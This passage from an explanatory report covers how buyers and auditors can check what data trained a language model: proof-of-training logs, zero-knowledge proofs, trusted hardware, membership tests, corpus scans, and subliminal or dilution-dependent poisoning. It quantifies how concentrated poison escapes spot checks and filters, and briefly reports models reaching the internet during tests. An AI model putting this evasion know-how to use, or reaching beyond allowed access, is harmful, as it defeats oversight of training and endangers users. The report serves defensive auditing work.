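The main defence against forgery is the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. The vendor has to compute it from the data:

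s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents, H is a hash function, and ∘ means joining values end to end. The vendor chooses the 32-bit number r so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure then turns the seed *s* into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. The vendor leaves the last documents in that order out of training so that the auditor can use them for comparison.

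A forger can no longer choose convenient starting weights, because the data determine them. Adding an invented document to the corpus doesn't work either, since changing even one character produces new starting weights and a new order of training data. Choi and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that finding a false corpus that fits an existing model would then be impractically hard.

The auditor works through the transcript as follows:

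1. Check that the last checkpoint is the model the vendor is selling.
2. Hash the declared documents, recompute the seed, and check the starting weights.
3. For each segment, meaning the training between two checkpoints, test whether the model memorised the documents it had supposedly just seen.
4. Look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far or the model's predictions suddenly got better or worse.
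5. Repeat the training for every suspicious segment and for a few random ones, and compare the weights.

The engineer in the earlier example, who saved money by starting from a downloaded model, would fail at step 2. To allow for hardware noise in step 5, the auditor divides the gap between the recorded and repeated weights by the average distance the two sets of weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the result is small enough.

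### How the memorisation test works

Retraining is expensive, so the auditor can do it for only a few segments. The memorisation test is cheap enough to run on all of them. It relies on the fact that a model predicts a document a little better just after training on it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a document *d* and a checkpoint with weights *W*, the memorisation score is:

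M(d, W) = average loss on the held-out documents − loss on d

The auditor then measures how much the score rose during segment *i*:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average held-out loss before the segment is 3.30 and the document's loss is 3.28, which gives a score of 0.02. After the segment, the losses are 3.25 and 3.13, so the score rises by 0.10 to 0.12.

One document is weak evidence, because losses vary for many reasons. The auditor samples perhaps 1% of the segment's documents and counts those whose loss rose by more than the median for the whole corpus. If the declared order were false, about half would exceed the median. A count of 600 out of 1,000 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

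The same measurements limit how much of the declared data the vendor could have skipped. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones. Suppose 10% of the held-out documents rose by less than some small amount. If the vendor had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of its documents would also have risen by less than that amount. If only 1% did, the vendor skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

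Choi and colleagues estimate that, with a 1% sample, these tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, at least up to the 1 billion parameters they tested.

### What the tests caught, and the 250-document threshold

Choi and colleagues tried four ways of cheating, using a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens.

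| What the cheating vendor did | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints had no memory of the earlier data |
| Smoothed over the jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints had not memorised their segments' data |
| Skipped some of the declared data | Too many documents showed no sign of memorisation |
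| Trained on undeclared data as well | The weights moved unusually far, and retraining gave a different result |

The last row matters most for poisoning, and the memorisation test failed there because an auditor can't test for documents that the vendor never declared. Only the movement of the weights and the retraining revealed the extra data.

The smallest addition they tried on GPT-2 was 5% of one segment, using computer code from GitHub. Each segment had 1,000 batches of 491,520 tokens, so the comparison with the gibberish experiments is:

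5% of a segment = about 24.6 million tokens

250 poisoned documents = 420,000 tokens, or 0.09% of a segment

The addition they detected was therefore about 59 times as large as a set of 250 documents that can implant a backdoor. All 250 would fit into a single batch. In a second experiment, on a 70-million-parameter model, they detected an addition of one thirty-second of a segment, which is still about 3%.

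Nobody has shown that retraining would distinguish a 0.09% addition from hardware noise. Even if it could, the auditor would have to retrain the poisoned segment. An auditor who picked two of GPT-2's 18 segments at random would have a one-in-nine chance of including it, and so small an addition might not change the weights enough to make the segment stand out. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, and they expect any check that uses much less compute than full retraining to miss changes to a few documents.

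The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because the seed has to come from data that exist before training. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, so the protocol's transcript might cover only the earlier stages of the hospital assistant's training.

### Recording every training step

A vendor can hide something in the long gaps between checkpoints. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) close these gaps by recording every training step as it happens.

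Before each training step, the software records a hash of the batch and short summaries of the model's weights and of the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts them. After the step it records new summaries. It then uses a random number computed from those records to select about 1% of steps to repeat as a check. The vendor has to commit to the result before learning whether a check will follow, so it can't cheat only on the unchecked steps. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, which makes the history hard to rewrite later.

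The buyer or auditor checks the chain of records, computes the same summary from the finished model, and looks for it in the chain. This requires no retraining. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest test, it lengthened training by up to 19%.

They also tested whether it would detect undeclared text in amounts similar to those in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments. It did so almost every time, while Choi and colleagues' memorisation test missed most additions. But they spread the extra text evenly through the training run, and the chance of detection depends on how many steps the vendor tampered with. If the software checks 1% of steps and a check always exposes tampering, the chance of escaping is:

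P(escape) = 0.99^k

where *k* is the number of tampered steps. A vendor that put one poisoned document into each of 250 steps would escape about 8% of the time. If it put all 250 into one step, it would escape 99% of the time.

Concentrating the poison in a few batches makes each example less effective, but four batches made up entirely of poison still worked in Souly and colleagues' test on Pythia. A vendor that hid four batches would go undetected 96% of the time. Checking more steps would help but would slow training. The system therefore protects well against undeclared data scattered through a run, but poorly against someone who knows how it works and concentrates the poison.

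It also relies on a disguised program that runs on the vendor's own computers and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the vendor can't forge this program's signatures. An AI agent they gave eight hours failed to produce a false record, but they did not commission a professional security audit. The assumption hardly matters if the vendor is only careless, but a dishonest vendor would have good reason to attack the program.

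Unlike ordinary page hashes, the records include a fingerprint of every short run of tokens in the training data, so an auditor can check whether the model was trained on a particular passage even if the page around it has changed. The records can also show that a passage was absent, which a hash tree can't do with a short proof. If researchers published the marmalade pages, a vendor with these records could answer the hospital's question directly.

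### Proofs that keep the data secret

An auditor following Choi and colleagues' protocol sees the vendor's data, weights and code, which few commercial vendors would allow. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this problem by letting a vendor show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to apply such proofs to training, which is to prove that the final model came from the committed data and a random seed by following every step in between.

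*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presented ZKAudit, a two-stage method that added a way to ask questions about the hidden data.

In the first stage, the vendor publishes commitments to its training examples and uses public random numbers to fix their order. It trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and produces proofs that it carried out each step correctly. It then publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

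In the second stage, a customer sends the vendor a program to run on the data or the model, such as one that checks whether the training set contains anything similar to a certain copyrighted picture. The vendor runs it and returns the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. The customer learns the result and the model's design but doesn't see the data or the weights.

Anyone can check one of these proofs in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one takes much longer. ZKAudit took up to 328 seconds to prove one training step, on one picture, for an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a vendor could prove the fine-tuning of a small image model for as little as $282 while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The copyright check on a set of 1,020 flower pictures cost $108.

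Later systems handle bigger models, but some of them prove much less.

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million parameters | One training step on one picture | Up to 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | One training step on 16 pictures | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion parameters | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | About 250 seconds |
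| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | How well the finished model predicts chosen text | 131 seconds |

Kaizen, introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), had a reported proving time of 22 minutes per training step, which a later version cut to about 15. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, even if GPT-2 were no larger than Kaizen's image model and used equally small batches.

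VeriLoRA works on models with up to 13 billion parameters because it proves changes only to an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also limits its proofs to an adapter. It proves that every batch came from the committed dataset, then combines the proofs for all the steps into one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural place to start. With this method, the company that adapts a general model for the hospital could prove what it had added. But the original model's training, which used the web-scraped text, would remain unproved.

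*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in the last row of the table, does not prove which data the vendor used, although its full title calls it a "proof of training". The vendor commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses some test text, then proves the model's loss on that text. This stops the vendor from swapping models or preparing for the test, but a poisoned model can still score well. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin. They estimated the 131 seconds from timings of the main operations, not from a complete proof.

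*ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answers to a dataset that an authority has approved, also without proving the training steps. Such a proof seems less likely to rule out extra, undeclared data, and the hospital needs to know whether there was any.

Existing proof methods are still far from practical for the largest language models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that these methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would turn a $100 million training run into a $50 trillion one. The methods also prove calculations done in whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips use rounded decimals. A vendor would have to train in whole-number arithmetic, which is slower, or accept a proof about a slightly different calculation from the one it ran.

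*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

### Hardware that vouches for a training run

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area in which a program can run without the machine's owner changing it. The processor can then sign a certificate showing that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). For training, the program would be the vendor's training code, the input would be the committed corpus, and the output would be the finished weights.

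This avoids most of the extra computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, because the processor does the ordinary calculation once. But the buyer has to trust the company that made the processor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious problem for treaties between governments, since only a few companies make the chips. A hospital may mind less, as it already trusts the same companies with its patient records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also estimate that chips designed specifically to verify training would take six to ten years to develop and install.

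Two recent designs try to avoid the wait by monitoring the cables between ordinary machines. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' plan, the vendor commits to its data, starting weights and model design, and hashes intermediate results as it trains. The auditor's device records the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks random steps, and the vendor must prove that the committed data and design would have produced the recorded traffic. The vendor would do this with a faster kind of zero-knowledge proof that checks samples of the calculation.

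They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has yet built the system. The plan does not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a design that several leading developers have adopted.

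*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on devices that copy network traffic and on random checks of committed records. The checks would run on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback once they mature. Unlike either plan, Liu and Sharma's system already works on real language models, but no special hardware protects its signing program.

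Allen and colleagues warn that a trusted computer can confirm that data came from a certain website, but not that the data are correct. This warning applies to all of these designs.

### Testing whether the model saw one document

A hospital whose vendor won't cooperate might try *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular document was in a finished model's training data. The usual sign is a low loss, because models tend to predict text they have seen a little better than text they haven't. The hospital can measure the loss itself if it has the model's weights, but through an API it can do so only if the service reports the probabilities of individual tokens.

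Choi and colleagues' memorisation test uses the same signal under much better conditions. Their auditor has checkpoints from just before and just after the model trained on each document, and combines the results from many documents, whereas the hospital has one finished model and one suspicious page. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation peaks right after training on a document and then fades, so the finished model may show almost no memorisation of a page it was trained on once, early in a run of 11 trillion tokens.

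Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several membership inference tests on the Pythia models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that most did barely better than guessing. They concluded that the tests do poorly mainly because developers train large models on enormous corpora and show them most documents only a few times, and because text inside the corpus overlaps heavily with text outside it.

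A test for whether a page was in the training data can give a false positive. The model might predict the page well because the page quotes a popular leaflet that appears on hundreds of other sites. To measure the false positive rate, researchers would need copies of the model trained in the same way but without that page, and nobody outside the company can make those for a commercial model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the result can't serve as proof without a known false positive rate.

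Comparing a page with newer pages that the model can't have seen doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. New pages mention new events and use different words, so the test may only be distinguishing old text from new.

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept some evidence that a website owner prepares in advance. Suppose the owner generates a million random strings, picks one at random, and publishes only that one. A model that never trained on the published string would have a one-in-a-million chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. This test could expose a vendor that had used a site it claimed to have left out. It wouldn't work for an attacker's pages, because nobody chose their wording at random.

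Zero-knowledge proofs could make membership tests a little more useful. With zkLLMPoT, a vendor could prove its model's loss on a page without giving the hospital the weights. The hospital would then know that the reported loss was correct, but it would still have to guess whether a low loss was due to training on that page or to something else.

The hospital can learn even less from a negative result. Liu and Sharma point out that statistical tests can usually give evidence that a model's developers used some data, but not that they left it out. A hospital worried about a poisoned page wants to confirm that the page was absent from the training data. A high loss on the page can't establish that, because the model may have been trained on it and retained little of its wording.

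### What a perfect proof would leave open

Suppose these problems were solved, and a vendor could easily prove that it had trained its model on corpus D and nothing else. If D included the marmalade pages, the proof would be valid, but the model would still be backdoored. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this among ZKAudit's main limitations, saying that it "does not protect against data poisoning attacks".

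A proof of training therefore protects the hospital from careless and dishonest vendors, but not from outsiders who post poison on the web. It does make searching D for poison worthwhile, because it shows that D contains every document that could have influenced the model during the proven training. Without the proof, an auditor could spend months searching a corpus that the vendor never used, and if the auditor found nothing, the hospital would still have learned nothing about the model. If the hospital already knew the phrase "marmalade lighthouse", a system like ZKAudit could in principle let it ask how many documents in D contain the phrase and get a provably correct answer without seeing the rest of D.

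## Searching the corpus for poison

Even if a vendor gives an auditor its whole corpus and proves that it trained the model on nothing else, the auditor usually won't know which trigger to look for. The auditor will know only that a few hundred documents among perhaps a billion might have poisoned the model, and that whoever wrote them may have tried to make them look ordinary.

### Reading a random sample

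An auditor could start by reading documents picked at random. If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and the auditor samples a fraction *f* of it, the chance of missing all of them is:

P(miss) = (1 − f)^250

For a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, *f* must be about 1.2%. In a corpus of one billion documents, that is a sample of about 12 million. If each is 750 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 68 years to read them, and would come across roughly three poisoned documents. The reader would also have to recognise the poison, and one who did so only half the time would need a sample twice as large.

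A more realistic sample of 10,000 documents has a one-in-400 chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents. If a careful reader finds no poison in the sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that poison makes up less than about 0.03% of the corpus, which could be as many as 300,000 documents. Sampling can therefore rule out widespread contamination but not an attack that uses 250 documents.

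An auditor is more likely to find poison by sampling pages where outsiders can write. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. If the same were true of the corpus, and all the poison were in comments, a sample of about 400,000 pages with comments would be enough. This approach would not help if the attacker had instead bought an expired domain and put the poison there.

### Scanning every document

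Software can read the whole corpus. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones (its false positive rate):

Poisoned documents flagged: 0.9 × 250 = 225

Clean documents flagged: 0.001 × 1 billion = 1 million

Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents is poisoned. One person working full time would need about eight years to check all the flagged documents at a minute each. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 4.4 million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

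Auditors can run a second detector on whatever the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 1,000 clean documents and 200 poisoned ones, few enough for people to read. In practice, detectors will often wrongly flag the same unusual documents, so more clean ones would remain.

The main obstacle to finding an unknown backdoor is the lack of definite signs to search for, rather than the volume of text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had reached the internet during tests. Anthropic could look for definite signs of this, such as web addresses. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier, narrower search had missed an incident because it left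 out some relevant transcripts.

The same detector is more useful to a vendor before training. The vendor could delete every flagged document without working out which of the million were poisoned. This would remove 0.1% of its corpus and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to implant the gibberish backdoor. After training, deleting documents no longer helps, and the auditor has to work out which flags are right. A hospital should therefore ask whether the vendor scanned its corpus before or after training, and what it did with the flagged documents.

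These calculations take the 90% recall for granted. Whether a real detector comes close depends on what the poison looks like.

### Repeated passages and unusual words

If an attacker pastes the same text on many pages, an auditor can find it by looking for repetition. Software splits each document into n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, and looks for runs that recur. Many developers already remove duplicate documents, but Graf and colleagues found that this did not change how many of their poisoned comments survived, probably because pages with the same comment under different articles are not duplicates. Comparing shorter passages would expose the repeated comments, but it would also flag harmless text that appears on many pages, such as cookie notices, software licences and popular quotations.

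An invented trigger can also stand out because ordinary text never contains it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that compares word frequencies in a suspect dataset with those in an ordinary one. On a known attack that uses the made-up word "BadMagick" as its trigger, the filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. But the test used a small fine-tuning set, and a web corpus is full of usernames, product names and spelling mistakes that are just as rare. A count of single words would also miss a trigger made of two ordinary words, like the marmalade phrase.

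### What token counts found in Chinese corpora

Word and phrase counts are better at showing what a corpus mostly contains. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) covers 11 open corpora and six yearly snapshots of the Chinese pages in Common Crawl.

They took a small sample of each and ran byte-pair encoding, which developers use to build a model's list of tokens. The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair, so a phrase that recurs often enough becomes a single token. This let the researchers find common spam phrases without knowing them in advance. A language model then sorted the tokens into six categories, using web search results to work out what each one meant. The researchers counted everything outside the "normal" category as pollution.

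| Corpus | Polluted share | Largest category of pollution |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38% | Pornography (76.10%) |
| mC4 | 25.41% | Gambling (23.17%) |
| HPLT | 4.95% | Pornography (1.95%) |
| WuDao | 0.50% | Odd or incomplete phrases (0.31%) |
| Common Crawl, 2025 | 38.01% | Pornography (30.53%) |
| Common Crawl, 2026 | 79.52% | Pornography (68.72%) |

The researchers counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these figures are not shares of documents. They also leave out a lot of ordinary text, since most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters. The figures are more useful for comparing corpora. Five collections that used trusted sources or stricter filtering had less than 1% pollution, so a buyer could use this kind of audit to judge how well a vendor cleans its text.

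The method also takes little compute. Using a 0.25% sample made the analysis about 148 times as fast and changed the estimated shares of the polluted categories by only about 4%. A fixed list of banned words would have done worse, because 96% of the polluted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 corpora.

But this pollution is mostly advertising, which need not have been aimed at language models, and there is a huge amount of it. A 0.25% sample of a billion documents would miss all 250 marmalade pages just over half the time. Even if it included one or two, the phrase would be far too rare to become a token.

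### Improbable text and outlying documents

Perplexity filters, which remove improbable text, are well suited to catching poison like the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An auditor should score short stretches of each page separately, because a burst of nonsense in a long, ordinary article may barely change the average. Harmless text such as gene sequences, parts lists and some poems also scores badly. The filters can miss fluent poison, such as the plain prose that Hu and colleagues used to teach agents to run a harmful command. Quality filters, which learn from examples of good and bad pages, have a similar weakness because they respond to how a page is written.

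Other detectors use embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned so that similar texts get similar lists. They flag documents whose embeddings lie far from the rest or form a small cluster. This suits poison that is out of place in its collection, such as imitation chatbot conversations among recipes. The method should work better on a fine-tuning set about a single subject than on a web corpus, which covers so many subjects that few documents look out of place.

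A September 2026 test gave detectors that advantage, and most of them still failed. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes to a set of mathematics examples and wants the finished model to reveal other contributors' questions. Some of the attacker's examples were normal questions with answers. In others, the prompt asked for a question on some topic and the reply gave one. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones and tried to find them with a language-model judge and with three anomaly detectors, which they ran on the prompts, the replies and both together.

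Five of the ten set-ups caught nothing. The best was a detector called CVDD, which learns what normal text in a collection looks like, applied only to the replies. It caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.369 × 0.388 ÷ 0.757 = 0.378

CVDD may have done best on the replies because a reply that consists of a question is unusual. Another detector caught 40% of the poison, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, about the same as picking examples at random.

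Poison made up about 2% of this dataset, roughly 80,000 times its share in a corpus with 250 poisoned documents among a billion. CVDD's precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean examples. With the same error rates on the larger corpus, it would flag 97 of the 250 poisoned documents and 13 million clean ones.

### Asking a language model to judge

An auditor can use a language model as a judge to classify documents as suspicious or not. This suits poison that is recognisable from its meaning, such as a page that recommends running a program from an unknown address or makes false claims about a vaccine. It can also detect the same idea in different words, which n-gram searches cannot. Judging a billion documents takes a lot of compute, so an auditor would probably run a less compute-intensive filter first, but any poison that the filter misses is never passed to the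 judge.

In Furukawa and Oprea's test, the judge caught about 4% of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.024. They had asked it to check each example for relevance, safety and privacy, among other things, and a request for a question about matrices passes all of these. The harm came from what the examples taught the model to do with other people's questions, which was not visible in any single example.

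### Tracing a bad answer back to its source

If the model has already produced bad output, an investigator can start from that output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for doing this with the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. The training data for the largest of these models comprises 3.16 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds passages in an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and least common ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

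The tool might find the source of a false medical claim that a model copied from a poisoned page, or the source of an address in a command that an agent ran. It would probably not find the marmalade pages, because the model makes up a new rhyme each time. The tool searches for passages from the answer, but the trigger is in the user's request, so an investigator would have to search for phrases from the request separately.

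Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the model's answer. Hundreds of other pages may contain the same sentence, and the model may have learned the idea from text that shares no wording with the answer.

Influence functions are meant to identify causes more directly. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a direction called its gradient. If a document's gradient points the same way as the gradient of the bad answer, training on that document probably made the answer more likely. But calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as training on the corpus once, and Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies the idea to much smaller fine-tuning sets. It tests whether the gradients of insecure programming examples line up with those of harmful answers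 that the trained models later gave on other subjects. For a web corpus, an investigator could use a text search to select a few thousand documents and calculate gradients only for those.

None of this helps until somebody has seen the bad behaviour.

### Poison that looks innocent one document at a time

Models can also pick up traits from text unrelated to those traits. In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" copy of the same model on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too, although an auditor who read every example would have seen only numbers. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

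The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small adapter. It also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

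Other researchers have passed traits between models through ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased text faithfully. Training on the paraphrases raised student models' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

Draganov and colleagues turned the idea into an attack that works between different families of models. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target. The remaining examples looked like training for brevity. For instance, the teacher answered a question about what an API is (a way for programs to communicate) with "A software intermediary."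 After training on the Reagan examples, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in about 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites.

The table compares how the same filters did on these examples and on the BadMagick attack.

| Filter | BadMagick poison caught | Innocent-looking poison caught | Wrongly flagged in a clean version of the innocent-looking data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
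| Language-model judge | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

The judge flagged clean answers more often than poisoned ones. Even when the researchers told it the target and exactly how the attack worked, it caught no more than 5.8% of the poison. Four methods based on embeddings also failed to stop the attack. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the attack, sometimes considerably, but Reagan still appeared in 60% of GPT-4.1's answers.

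In most of these experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, and the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Someone who can add only 250 pages to a web corpus probably couldn't use this attack. It is a bigger concern for post-training data, especially when a vendor buys examples that someone else's model wrote. Draganov and colleagues also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

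Anthropic researchers Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

If single documents reveal nothing, an auditor can examine the collection as a whole. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that averages a model's internal representations over an entire dataset and looks for a hidden trait in the average. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording where data came from and testing the model that generated it. A vendor with such records could question the model that wrote its examples about a particular topic, such as Reagan.

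### Poison that needs clean data to work

An auditor might test a suspicious batch of documents by training a small model on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that this test can miss a working backdoor.

A teacher model, told to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The same teacher also wrote 100,000 clean lists for other users, without the instruction. A new student trained on both sets answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of those that didn't. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, led to German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

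Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of credit. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). The task takes up most of the example, so the student links German mainly to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves only the name. Their simplified model of the process predicts what fraction *L* of the teacher's behaviour the student will show when it sees the trigger:

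L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly the student resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives:

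No clean lists: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03

100,000 clean lists: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76

These are close to the measured rates of 0% and 72%. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03. This matches the experiment, in which adding general instructions instead of number lists produced no German.

The effect also appeared without a teacher. The team trained a model on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name that had fallen out of use since the 1830s. The model rarely behaved like someone from the 19th century. After the team added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, all answered with modern names, it behaved that way in 71.9% of its replies to Michael.

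For the hospital, this matters most when its vendor buys fine-tuning examples from several suppliers. One supplier's discharge letters might carry a hidden trait along with a distinctive heading, while another's are clean and lack that heading. If the vendor tests each delivery separately, both could pass, and the backdoor would appear only in the model trained on both. It would be safer to test the complete mixture, or at least to mix each delivery with clean letters of the same kind before testing it. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing headings, templates and other features that reveal the source, though they haven't tested this.

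The experiments used small models and did not test pretraining. A web corpus already contains plenty of clean text, so an outsider who plants pages would not have to add more to dilute the poison, but would still need to plant enough of it. In the German experiment, the backdoor required about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

### When somebody knows the trigger

Poisoned documents are easier to find once a researcher, an informer or an earlier victim reveals the trigger. An attacker can reword the rest of each page, but a backdoor that depends on an exact phrase needs that phrase in all or most of the poisoned documents, so searching for the phrase finds those documents whether or not they look suspicious.

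Searching a large corpus quickly requires an index. Programs can build one by sorting every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Both occurrences of "an" are now next to each other, at the start of "ana" and "anana". A program can likewise jump to a phrase in a sorted index of a corpus and count its occurrences without reading the rest.

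In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed version of such an index for about 46 terabytes of text. It covers the public training corpora the Pile and DCLM-baseline, as well as three Common Crawl releases from January to March 2025. One large computer would take 50 days to build it, and 75 working in parallel would take 19 hours. Counting a short phrase takes less than half a second, and retrieving a passage that contains it takes a few seconds. Anyone can search the index through a web page, so a hospital employee could look up "marmalade lighthouse" without downloading anything. But the newest text in the index was collected well before Poison Fountain appeared.

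An exact search can also miss copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which used a similar index to count sentences from books, notes that a curly quotation mark or a different line break is enough to prevent a match. The count is therefore a minimum. A count of zero can also mean the index is offline or the query was badly formed. An auditor should first search for something known to be in the corpus, then try the trigger with different spelling, capitals and punctuation.

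If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, there may be no fixed phrase to search for. An auditor who knows the topic can still collect the pages about it and have a language model compare them, which takes far less compute than having it judge the whole corpus.

### When the corpus is missing

The company that sells the hospital its assistant may never have had the pretraining corpus. The firm that trained the underlying model may have deleted it to save storage or because of privacy or copyright concerns. Liu and colleagues say their tracing tool would work for any language model if whoever runs the service has all of the model's training data.

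Sometimes the searchable index covers only part of the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* uses an index of OLMo-2's pretraining data that leaves out a separate mix of text from the last stage of pretraining. If an auditor searched that index for a trigger phrase and found nothing, the phrase could still be in the missing mix. Auditors therefore need to compare what they searched with what the vendor used at each stage of training.

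Common Crawl keeps its old releases, so an auditor could rebuild much of a deleted corpus if the vendor recorded which releases it used and kept its filtering code. Pages that the vendor downloaded from a list of addresses may have changed since then, and outsiders can't recreate licensed or user data. An auditor who can't rebuild the corpus could search an open one from the same months. Finding the marmalade pages there would show that crawlers had reached them, and would be a good reason to question the vendor. Failing to find them would be weak evidence that the vendor's corpus was clean, since its crawler may have visited other sites.

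A vendor that no longer has the text but kept page hashes, or records like those in Liu and Sharma's system, could still check for poison that somebody has already identified. These fingerprints don't preserve the style, subject or meaning that a detector would examine, so an auditor looking for poison that nobody has identified can test only the model.

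## Testing the model without the corpus

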